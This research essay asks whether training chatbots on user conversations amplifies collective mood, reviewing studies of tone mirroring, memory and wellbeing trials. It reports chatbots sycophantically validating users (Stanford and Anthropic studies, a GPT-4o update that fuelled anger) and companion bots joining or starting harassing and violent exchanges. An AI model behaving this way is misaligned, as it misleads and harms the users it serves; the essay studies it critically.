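# Does training chatbots on user interactions amplify collective mood?

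## What would it mean for a chatbot to amplify a collective mood?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. People ask these programs for help with homework and broken code, and also talk to them about grief, arguments with their partners and worry about the news. Developers keep records of many of these conversations and may use some of them to train later versions. If many users are angry at the same time, the chatbot's replies take on some of that anger, and the developer trains on those exchanges, will later versions return that anger to all users in a stronger form?

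A collective mood is the average emotional state of a population of users over some period, such as a week. A chatbot amplifies that mood if it leaves it stronger than it would have been otherwise. Any claim of amplification needs to specify what the chatbot is being compared with, because a reply can leave someone angrier than no reply would have, but less angry than a call to a furious friend would have.

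### One bad Monday

Suppose a large bank freezes its customers' accounts one morning, and by noon several hundred thousand people have asked a chatbot about it. One customer types that the managers are thieves and asks what she can do. The link from user to reply is the effect of her message on the reply's emotional tone, meaning the emotion the text expresses and how strongly. The reply may be indignant on her behalf, soothing or flat. The link from reply to user is the reply's effect on her mood, which leaves her angrier or calmer than she would have been without it.

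Then she presses a thumbs-up button, argues, or closes the window. The developer may later add the exchange and her reaction to a training set, which links the user to the training data. Months later, the developer releases a new version trained partly on this material, and it answers a teenager abroad who has never heard of the bank. If its tone differs from what it would have been without that Monday, the training data is also linked to the next model.

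The loop amplifies the anger only if the anger passes through all four links and comes out stronger than it went in. A chatbot that answers angry users calmly is responding to their anger but not passing it on. A developer might also remove the angriest conversations before training. So evidence for one link is only weak evidence for the others.

### Where users come into the making of a chatbot

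Training starts with pretraining, in which a model practises predicting the next piece of text across a vast body of mostly human writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that a model probably needs some internal representation of how people feel to predict text well, because a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. A model can therefore write angrily before any chatbot user has interacted with it, so an angry reply doesn't prove that it learned from angry users.

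Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on example replies written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI published this account after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that had, among other faults, fuelled users' anger.

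Users' moods could affect training at several points, because real conversations can supply the prompts, the example replies, or the ratings behind a reward signal. Moods could also affect which version a company releases, even without training on users' words. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which give a candidate version to a small share of users and compare its ratings and usage with those of the current version. If the test ran during the week of the bank freeze, the company might pick the version that angry people liked.

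### How far a mood can carry

Within a conversation, the model produces each reply from the whole exchange so far, so the customer's opening outburst is still part of the input ten replies later. The conversation does not change the model, and without stored memory, nothing from it carries over to a new conversation.

Stored memory lasts longer, because some chatbots keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. When our customer asks for help with a cover letter on Thursday, the input may include a line about her fight with the bank. Research on memory has mostly looked at sycophancy, which is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found more sycophancy with them than when models were given the earlier chat history itself. The step that extracts the notes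 contributed substantially to the sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, came closer to studying tone. They attached invented user profiles to prompts for nine models and found that emotional validation and deferential hedging generally increased. But the profiles listed traits such as age, education and personality, not the user's recent moods. These studies leave open whether a user's anger one day affects the tone of what a chatbot writes for them on an unrelated task days later.

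Retraining is slower, and it is the only one of these routes that changes the model for everyone. The original mood has probably faded by the time a new version comes out, but retraining could preserve a way of responding that the model would then apply to the next mood.

A collective mood can rise without any training on user interactions. If a chatbot responds indignantly to several hundred thousand angry customers in one afternoon, the average user may well be angrier by evening. But the existing chatbot would have caused that, so it would not show that training amplifies mood.

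### Baseline tone and tone response

A simple line describes the habit of responding:

c = b + s × m

Here m is the tone of the user's message and c is the tone of the reply. The baseline tone, b, is the reply's tone when the message is neutral. The tone response, s, is how much the reply's tone changes when the user's tone changes by one unit. Suppose the customer's message scores −6 on a scale from −10 (furious or distraught) through 0 (neutral) to +10 (delighted).

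These first examples set b to 0. If s is 1.2, the reply scores −7.2, and she gets back more anger than she sent. If s is 0.5, the reply scores −3, which is still angry but milder than her message. If s is −0.5, the reply scores +3 and counters her mood.

A high baseline can hide a strong response to tone. With b at 2 and s at 1.2, the reply scores −5.2, which is milder than the message even though s is above 1. Amplification is also possible when s is below 1, since a reply at −3 might leave the customer angrier than a neutral reply would have. We need a separate calculation to tell whether the effects of replies that only partly match the customer's tone build up across many users and versions.

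Retraining can change either number, with quite different results. Suppose the current model has b = 1 and s = 0.4.

| Model | Reply to a neutral message (m = 0) | Reply to an angry message (m = −6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current: b = 1, s = 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| More cheerful: b = 3, s = 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Follows users more closely: b = 1, s = 0.8 | 1.0 | −3.8 | 4.8 |

The cheerful version has a brighter tone with everyone, but the bank freeze shifts its replies by the same amount as before. Only the higher s makes the model follow mood more. Likewise, if a week of angry conversations only lowered b, the next version would be grumpier with all its users, perhaps to their detriment, but the next piece of bad news would shift its tone no further than the last one did.

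Sofroniew and colleagues found something close to a pure change in b when they compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. They measured internal activity patterns associated with emotion words, just before each reply began. Post-training strengthened the patterns for subdued emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally charged prompts (a correlation of 0.90) but somewhat larger on the charged ones, so s may have moved a little as well. These patterns predict the tone of a reply but aren't the same thing as its tone. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate any part users played in it.

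A developer could change s by rewarding emotional matching. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likable a chatbot's replies are, includes a scoring guide with the message "I finally got into MIT!" The guide gives full marks to a reply that mirrors the excitement, slightly lower marks to one that is a little more measured, and a poor rating to "That's nice." Training on such a score would push s up towards 1, at least for happy users. It probably wouldn't push s far beyond 1, since the guide also marks down emotion of the wrong intensity.

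Researchers can estimate s from conversations. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. They scored each turn for eight emotions and measured how the chatbot's score varied with that of the user turn just before it. The slopes ranged from 0.068 for surprise to 0.333 for joy, with anger at 0.113. If these slopes estimate s, it is above 0 and well below 1, and it differs by emotion, so a realistic model needs a separate line for each. Chu and colleagues write that chatbots "amplify" emotional signals. Part of their evidence is that a chatbot's scores rose above its own average after an emotional outburst from the user, but any s above 0 would produce that. The numbers are also rough, because people choose which screenshots to post and the scores record a classifier's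 confidence that an emotion is present, which only approximates its strength.

### A calm reply can still take sides

The formula leaves out stance, which is the position a text takes on a claim, a person or an action. If the chatbot tells the customer in a neutral tone that her conclusion about the managers is reasonable given the circumstances, it still endorses an accusation of theft. It could instead share her indignation about the locked account but dispute her accusation by explaining that a court ordered the freeze.

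Political scientists and linguists encountered this problem long before chatbots. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example of someone "so excited" to see Donald Trump leave the White House, where the sentence is happy but its stance towards him is negative. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how well one could infer a tweet's stance from knowing whether its sentiment was positive or negative, and concluded that sentiment alone was not enough.

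Chatbots seem rather good at endorsing users calmly. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A chatbot can also endorse a view by leaving it unchallenged. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the research behind Stanford's article, point out that a model implicitly accepts X when it answers "I think X. What should I do?" with only practical suggestions.

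The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment that varies tone and stance separately. The researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves as someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed that person's conduct or did not, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised participants' sense of being in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 1.3 points. Style made no significant difference to either.

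The experiment shows that a developer could make a chatbot's tone completely neutral without changing what convinces an angry user she is right. Tone may still matter, because the experiment measured judgments and intentions rather than anger, and a warm style is not the same as an angry one.

Studies that mix mood and stance can mislead. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative wordings and reported that negative prompts rarely drew negative answers, which he called an "emotional rebound". But his negative prompts were worded like "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration", and he had GPT-4 rate whether its own answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position, which measures stance. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because the abstract's percentages for negative prompts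 match the results for all 156 prompts together but differ from the percentages for negative prompts in the paper's own breakdown.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test the link from user to reply by making the same request many times in several tones and scoring the tone of the replies. The scores for neutral requests give b, and the differences in score between request tones give s.

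Testing whether a chatbot's replies affect users' moods requires a randomised experiment on people. Researchers would randomly assign participants to chatbots whose replies differ only in tone and measure mood before and after, with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot as the comparison. *How Human is AI?* (2026) comes close to testing both links, from user to reply and from reply to user. Participants expressed praise, blame or anger towards ChatGPT, and the researchers examined whether its answers changed and whether the emotion carried over into how participants then wrote to other people. But typing an angry prompt might make someone's next email harsher whatever ChatGPT answered, so researchers would have to vary the reply to isolate its effect.

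Outsiders can learn much less about the link from user to training data, because the evidence is in developers' records. They would need to know which conversations from the week of the freeze went into training, in what proportion, and whether angry users rated replies differently from calm ones. A privacy policy that allows training on conversations shows only that the link could exist.

The cleanest test of the link from training data to the next model is to train two copies of one model on material that differs only in mood, then compare b and s. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a similar test for beliefs, fine-tuning ten models on replies to the same situations, with only the belief behind the replies varied. In situations left out of training, the share of choices that fitted the trained belief rose from 16.7% to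 between 31% and 41%. So a narrow difference in training replies can also change a model's choices in other situations. However, these replies were purpose-made, and in a real training set one angry week would be a small part of a very large mixture.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a full loop of this kind, again for beliefs, in which models learn beliefs from people, reinforce them, absorb the reinforced versions and feed those back. Testing directly for such a loop in mood would require a developer to train two versions of a chatbot from the same starting point, one on conversations from the angry week and one on an equal number from a calm week. The developer would then assign users to them at random and wait for the next piece of bad news. If users of the first version then became angrier than users of the second, that would demonstrate the loop. Nobody appears to have published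 such a test on a deployed chatbot. Checking whether users' messages grew angrier after a new release would be far easier, but the news and the users also change between releases, so either could explain the increase.

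## Do chatbots take on the emotional tone of their users?

Chatbots take on their users' emotional tone to some extent. In the screenshots that Chu and colleagues collected from Reddit, companion chatbots weakly followed their users' emotions, but those conversations date from 2022 and 2023. Experiments on general assistants like ChatGPT have mostly measured qualities related to tone, such as the quality of answers or whether they agree with the user.

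### Share the joy, calm the anger

People may not want a chatbot to match their every mood. In October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Svikhnushina and Pu asked 18 people how a chatbot should respond to their feelings (*Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, 2020). They wanted it to be happy when they were happy, to show compassion and interest when they were sad or lonely, and to support them without judgement when they were frustrated. When they were angry, they preferred that it disengage, and one suggested it should threaten to turn itself off unless the user calmed down.

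Svikhnushina and Pu cite a system configured to minimise the emotional gap between message and reply, whatever the emotion, but they advised designers to mirror only positive emotions. Their study had only 18 participants, recruited through acquaintances, so it can't establish how common these wishes are, and none of the participants had used a chatbot made for open-ended conversation. But a chatbot built to their wishes would have a tone response (s) near 1 for joy and near or below 0 for anger, so it would pass on a population's good moods and damp its bad ones.

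### Thirty thousand screenshots

Chu and colleagues come closest to measuring s. They gathered 107,033 images that users had posted on Reddit forums about companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, of which 39,554 showed conversations with a chatbot. An image-reading model transcribed these conversations, with about 90% accuracy on a sample of 200 that people checked. The median conversation was only five turns long. A classifier trained on Reddit comments scored the emotions in the conversations from 0 to 1.

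Several of the paper's tests check whether the user's emotions and the chatbot's are related at all. One takes the strongest emotion in each user turn and in the reply, and compares the pairings with what chance would produce. The resulting chi-squared statistic is 15,900.96, but this statistic grows with the number of pairs, and the paper's turn counts imply up to about 98,000 of them. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for sample size, is roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which is a real but modest link.

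In another test, the average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.46, significantly above zero. That result was almost guaranteed, because none of the scores can be negative and so this kind of similarity can't be negative either. A third test is more informative because it compares real conversations with randomly matched users and chatbots. The emotions in the real pairs followed each other more closely.

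The slopes linking each reply's score to the user's matter most for the question of amplification. They account for differences between conversations. Both scores use the same scale, so a slope of 1 would mean that the reply's score rises as much as the user's. The paper's text gives a range of 0.089 to 0.333, but its table has a lower value for surprise. The third column below shows the predicted rise in the reply's score when the user's rises by 0.5.

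| Emotion | Slope | Rise in the reply's score | Chatbots' average compared with users' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | 0.17 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | 0.15 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | 0.10 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | 0.08 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | 0.06 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | 0.06 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | 0.04 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | 0.03 | No clear difference |

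The chatbots mirrored their users' emotions at reduced strength, and mirrored anger less than joy, much as the 2019 interviewees had wanted. The true slopes are probably steeper than these, since random errors in scoring users' messages pull a slope towards zero. But random error would have to account for almost 90% of the variation in users' anger scores for the true slope for anger to reach 1, above which the chatbots would be amplifying anger.

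The averages can show whether chatbots add emotion of their own, which the slopes don't measure. If replies follow anger only weakly, they will be less angry than the messages on average, even if the chatbot has no cheerful habits of its own. But with a slope of a third, replies can be more joyful than messages on average only if chatbots also express joy that users didn't, which is a matter of baseline tone (b). The same goes for sadness. The extra sadness may be commiseration, such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this", that the classifier counts as sadness.

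Some of the link may also come from users taking on the chatbot's tone. Users were the first to cross a score of 0.5 for seven of the eight emotions, so the tone usually started with them. But in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers told GPT-4 to act either anxious or not, and the sentiment of participants' messages was associated with the sentiment of GPT-4's. In an ordinary conversation, an emotional reply could affect the tone of the user's next message and still be in the model's input when it writes again.

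### Angry with the user or on the user's behalf

In a separate analysis, Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to score turns for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. More than a quarter of the conversations contained a turn that scored above 0.5. After a user's first such turn, the chatbots' scores rose above their long-term averages, with slopes of 0.116 for harassment and 0.209 for sexual content. By GPT-4.1's classification, the chatbots went along with about 60–70% of sexual and violent outbursts and about 45% of harassment, and rarely refused. These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1's labels matched human ones only 61.3% of the time in a sample of 100.

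The paper describes the chatbots as reactive because users had more first outbursts in the opening turn. From the second turn onwards, the chatbots had more in every category except self-harm. Over the four turns the paper reports, chatbots had 2,339 first outbursts of harassment and users had 1,947, which is hard to reconcile with the chatbots only reacting to users.

These harm scores measure content, and violent role-play can be cheerful. The paper's examples also suggest that the anger slope of 0.113 may mix sympathy with retaliation. In one, a user swears at the chatbot, which "screams in rage" and demands to know what the user's problem is. In another, a user claims to have murdered a family, and the chatbot calls the user a monster. The chatbot is angry with the user in both cases. A chatbot that shared the indignation of the customer whose bank froze her account would be angry with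 the bank instead, but an anger score can't distinguish the two.

People's choices about which screenshots to post could also bias the slopes. When Chu and colleagues grouped the comments under posts with harmful chatbot output, the most common theme was humour and entertainment. A furious comeback is funnier than a polite change of subject, and a preference for posting comebacks would inflate the slopes. But a cheerful reply to terrible news is also funny, and posts like that would lower them. It is impossible to tell from the screenshots which effect is larger. The researchers acknowledge that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges, and they call for users to volunteer full chat histories.

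### Experiments on the emotion in a prompt

Experiments avoid the selection problem. *How Human is AI?* randomly assigned employed Americans with supervisory duties to use one of four tones with GPT-4o. Participants asked it for a public statement from a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. They then asked twice for improvements while praising the chatbot, blaming it, expressing anger at it or staying neutral. Four raters who didn't know the assigned tone scored the statement's improvement from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.84 with a neutral tone, 3.70 with praise and 3.53 with anger. The average with blame, 3.32, did not differ significantly from neutral.

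So emotion in the prompt changed the output, at least among the 131 of 200 participants who remained in this analysis. Most of the others hadn't followed the instructions, and dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups. The experiment leaves open whether the *tone* of the output changed, since a press release can improve without a change in tone. The researchers ran the emotion classifier that Chu and colleagues had used, but only on the participants' prompts. Running it on GPT-4o's replies would have given a rough estimate of s.

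In a second task, GPT-4o had to decide whether the company should warn its customers and risk collapse, or stay silent. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the result. According to the abstract, anger made GPT-4o put less weight on corporate interests, but according to the results section, anger reduced the weight on the public interest and blame reduced the weight on corporate interests. The paper also reports an average of 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is impossible on its 1-to-5 scale. These findings should not count as evidence until someone resolves these problems.

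Finally, participants wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had forgotten a product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more negative emails (2.21 against 1.38 on a five-point scale) and more hostile ones (2.08 against 1.21) than those who had praised it. The paper reports no difference between either group and the neutral one. Blaming a chatbot may have made people more negative, or praising it may have made them less so, and GPT-4o's replies may not have contributed to the difference.

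*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that doctors may either treat or watch. The researchers described each case to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in the patient's voice, and in some versions added a statement of anxiety about either having treatment or going without it.

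The three models responded to the anxiety quite differently. GPT-5.4 never opened a reply with an empathic phrase. Claude did in 48% of replies to patients who feared treatment and 28% of replies to those who feared going without it. Gemini did in 40% and 85%, respectively. The researchers didn't count these phrases in replies to the neutral version, so s can't be calculated from these results. But the differences between models suggest that a single value of s would describe chatbots poorly.

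Opening a reply with empathy isn't mirroring, either. A chatbot that writes "I understand how frightening this is" acknowledges the user's fear without expressing fear itself. When patients feared going without treatment, Gemini's replies had the most frequent empathy and the highest density of confident wording in the study, and an anxious writer would be unlikely to sound so confident.

The anxiety affected some of the advice. When the patient feared treatment, Claude switched from recommending it to hedging in ten cases and never did the reverse. Most recommendations stayed the same. Across the three models, 18 of the changes between treatment options moved away from the specialists' decision and ten moved towards it.

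*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) uses a cleaner design, putting one emotional sentence before a question and leaving the question unchanged. It studies how well models perform the task, but scoring the tone of their replies to such prompts would measure s directly.

Developers can also change the tone of replies without retraining. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, receives the same gushing compliment under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Under a calm prompt it thanks the user and offers help. Under an emotional one it declares that its heart is fluttering. One message can't tell us whether the emotional prompt raised s or simply made the model more effusive with everybody. (The dataset also labels this delighted message as sadness, so its labels need some caution.)

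### A useless answer can spoil a mood

Users' moods also depend on how helpful the chatbot is. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions*, followed 46 undergraduates through an academic writing task with AI help. They classed each student's mood at each step as positive, neutral or negative, and had experts rate each AI reply as low, medium or high quality. They then fitted a Markov chain in which the chance of each next mood depends only on the current mood and the quality of the latest reply.

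Among students who scored low on emotional stability, a neutral mood turned negative after 88% of poor replies and positive after 88% of good ones. More stable students stayed neutral after 78% of poor replies.

Those percentages are suspiciously high. Luo and colleagues inferred moods from the students' prompts and from interviews conducted afterwards, when students who had finished the task might remember the session more fondly. They also list "Can you explain the solution you gave in another way?" as an example of a *positive* message. They didn't assign reply quality at random, and they point out that a user's mood may affect how well they word a prompt, and so how good an answer they get.

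The study doesn't measure the tone of the AI's replies, so it can't show mirroring, but it offers another explanation for some of the apparent mirroring in natural conversations. If the chatbot gives our bank customer a dead phone number, her next message will be angrier and the reply will probably be apologetic. Both tones change because the answer was wrong, but a regression on such conversations would attribute part of the change in the chatbot's tone to her mood.

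### Can a chatbot be anxious?

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial of AI-based therapy, mentions research suggesting that models may show metaphorical "state anxiety" after exposure to stories of trauma. State anxiety is how anxious someone is at the moment, rather than how anxious they tend to be, and psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire.

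A person who ticks "very much" beside a statement like "I feel tense" is reporting something they can feel, but a language model's answer is just more text, and a harrowing story earlier in the conversation makes an anxious answer more likely. A higher score is therefore evidence that distressing input changes later output. It doesn't show that the model has a mood that would outlast the conversation, or how the model would write to a distressed customer, because the same model might tick "tense" and then give calm advice.

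We can learn a little more from a model's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that distinguished each emotion from the others. They then gave it prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. When a user described a colleague who had won a promotion by taking credit for the user's work, the "angry" pattern became active just before Claude's reply. But the "loving" pattern also became active, as it did in the other 11 scenarios. The researchers interpreted this as a tendency towards empathetic replies, which is consistent with a chatbot that recognises anger and responds with sympathy.

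Researchers disagree about what these patterns represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure on new stories using static word vectors, which assign each word the same list of numbers in every context. These reproduced much of the evidence that the patterns stand for emotion concepts. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still be full of words that tend to appear near it. The replication did not use Claude, and it doesn't explain why, in a separate experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues could change which activities Claude said it preferred by artificially strengthening some of the patterns.

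Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, raise a different objection. They argue that human emotions have variable neural signatures, and that the consistent patterns in Claude do not fit this variability well. A feedback loop in collective mood does not depend on whether the model feels anything, because users read its replies and developers train on them either way.

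### Pushing until the chatbot agrees

A chatbot can also endorse its users' views, a tendency called sycophancy. Psychiatric researchers quoted in Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* treat sycophancy and the mirroring of users' language as separate contributors to delusions. The data from real use is much better for sycophancy than for tone.

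The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It measured sycophancy only in the roughly 38,000 of these where people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

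Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In the relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was wrong after hearing only the user's account. This is similar to telling our customer that her bank's managers are thieves.

The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic attributes this to the difficulty of staying neutral under pressure with only one side of the story. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because Claude can only be marked down for giving in to a challenge if a user makes one. The analysis also doesn't separate angry objections from polite ones, so it can't show whether anger produces more agreement than calm persistence.

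Wording alone may shift a chatbot's answer. In Bardol's experiment, GPT-4 rated half of its answers as affirmative when the question began with a statement like "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration", compared with 15% when the question was neutral. These figures are tentative because he collected only one answer per prompt. They also show that a user's expressed certainty can affect an answer without any expression of mood.

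Anthropic used the patterns it found in pushback to write artificial relationship conversations, and trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on them. It then gave the new models the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and less often in other subjects too. Much else changed between the two versions, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data.

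## Do chatbots change how their users feel?

People tend to feel a little better just after talking to a chatbot. Randomised trials lasting several weeks have found little change in loneliness or mental health attributable to the chatbot, though people who choose to use one heavily tend to be doing worse. Nearly all the chatbots in these trials had a friendly or neutral tone. None of the trials tested whether an angry reply leaves an angry person angrier, so they provide better evidence about the effects of baseline tone (b) than about the effects of tone response (s).

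### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of the trial, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) adds an analysis of the conversations.

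Each participant received a special account and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three tasks. The versions were text only, a voice with an engaging personality, and a voice with a more distant and professional one. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", some received a practical one on a subject like budgeting, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

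Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (roughly, compulsive or unhealthy use). On average, participants became less lonely over the month but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. People who sign up at a low point often feel better a month later anyway. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished, so the results would make ChatGPT's effects look better than they were if the people it upset were more likely to quit.

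Participants were randomly assigned to one of the nine combinations, and in the revised version of their paper Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of that assignment. Phang and colleagues had described a more encouraging result for the two voices, with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than with text. But that result adjusts for how long people used ChatGPT, which participants chose themselves after they had been assigned a version.

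Comparing talkers and typists who used the chatbot for the same amount of time can mean comparing different kinds of people, despite the random assignment. For example, an engaging voice might keep an average person talking for ten minutes a day, while only unusually keen people type for that long. This may well have happened, since the engaging voice with a free choice of topic was the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users.

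The most consistent pattern in the trial was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to use it. Someone whose partner left her in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier at the end, without one causing the other. Even Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), who want governments to act on the risks of heavy use, accept in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* that these findings don't establish a cause.

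The trial provides less evidence about mood itself. Participants rated how positive and how stirred up they felt after each day's session but not before, so the ratings can't show how a session changed their mood.

The conversations offer a small test of whether a chatbot's tone affects what people write. Phang and colleagues used automatic classifiers to detect emotional cues, such as a chatbot calling someone "honey" or a user asking for support. The engaging voice produced more of these cues than the neutral voice, as it was instructed to, but the users' side of the conversations did not show the same difference. The classifiers covered signs of intimacy and need more than good or bad mood, so this is only a hint that a warmer chatbot doesn't necessarily lead users to use more emotional language.

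### Turning the warmth up and down

A larger trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did measure users' mood before and after each conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly.

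The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 89% of participants completed the trial.

People felt more positive after talking to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones, by an average of 2.5 points out of 100 after accounting for how they had felt just beforehand. The benefit of the friendlier versions shrank by 0.12 points per session. The colder versions showed a decline of 0.04 points per session, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If we take both declines at face value, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points over the 20 sessions, more than half its average size.

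This is close to the experiment we would want for testing whether a chatbot's replies affect its user's mood, and it found that a warmer chatbot leaves people in a slightly better mood than a colder one. But it doesn't isolate tone, because the friendly versions also joked, claimed to have had experiences and confided in the user, and any of these could cheer someone up. Part of the gap may also come from the cold versions lowering people's mood, since they were deliberately made to behave differently from the normal model.

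After four weeks, friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed only a very small effect. It also found no clear effect on loneliness and social connection.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who had spent the month talking about emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had discussed policy, a difference that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. To find out whether emotional conversations were harmful or policy discussions were helpful, Kirk and colleagues used a separate trial in which 1,506 people had a single conversation at the start of the month. People who had talked about their feelings for a month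 had about the same emotional health as those who had done so once, while a month of discussing policy was associated with a gain of 0.09 standard deviations.

The researchers conclude that emotional conversations may be an opportunity cost more than a direct harm. That reading seems fair but tentative. They didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, and the paper puts the policy gain at 0.09 with a range of uncertainty from 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

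The friendly versions also made users sadder when conversations ended. Participants rated this sadness each week, and users of the friendly versions scored six points higher out of 100. It rose for everybody during the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Making a chatbot warmer might therefore improve users' moods during a conversation and worsen them slightly when it ends.

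### Word games, diaries and strangers

Other trials compared using a chatbot with another activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to use a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Both groups did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, so the comparison isn't distorted by people giving up. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with others.

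On days 7 and 14, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game group, averaging about 1.9 versus 1.5. Whether this is a good sign depends on the reason. A pleasant chat might make someone more eager to see her friends, or it might remind her that she hasn't seen them in weeks.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a trial of 300 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. The researchers assigned them to message a chatbot daily, to message another randomly chosen new student, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen actively and be a friendly, positive and supportive friend. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students with a human partner and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

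Without the journal group, we might have credited the chatbot with that 2%. In-person contact may also explain some of the human partner's advantage over the chatbot. According to Metko, who summarised the study for the newsletter BrainPost, the student pairs met in person at the start, and fellow students could also see each other outside the study.

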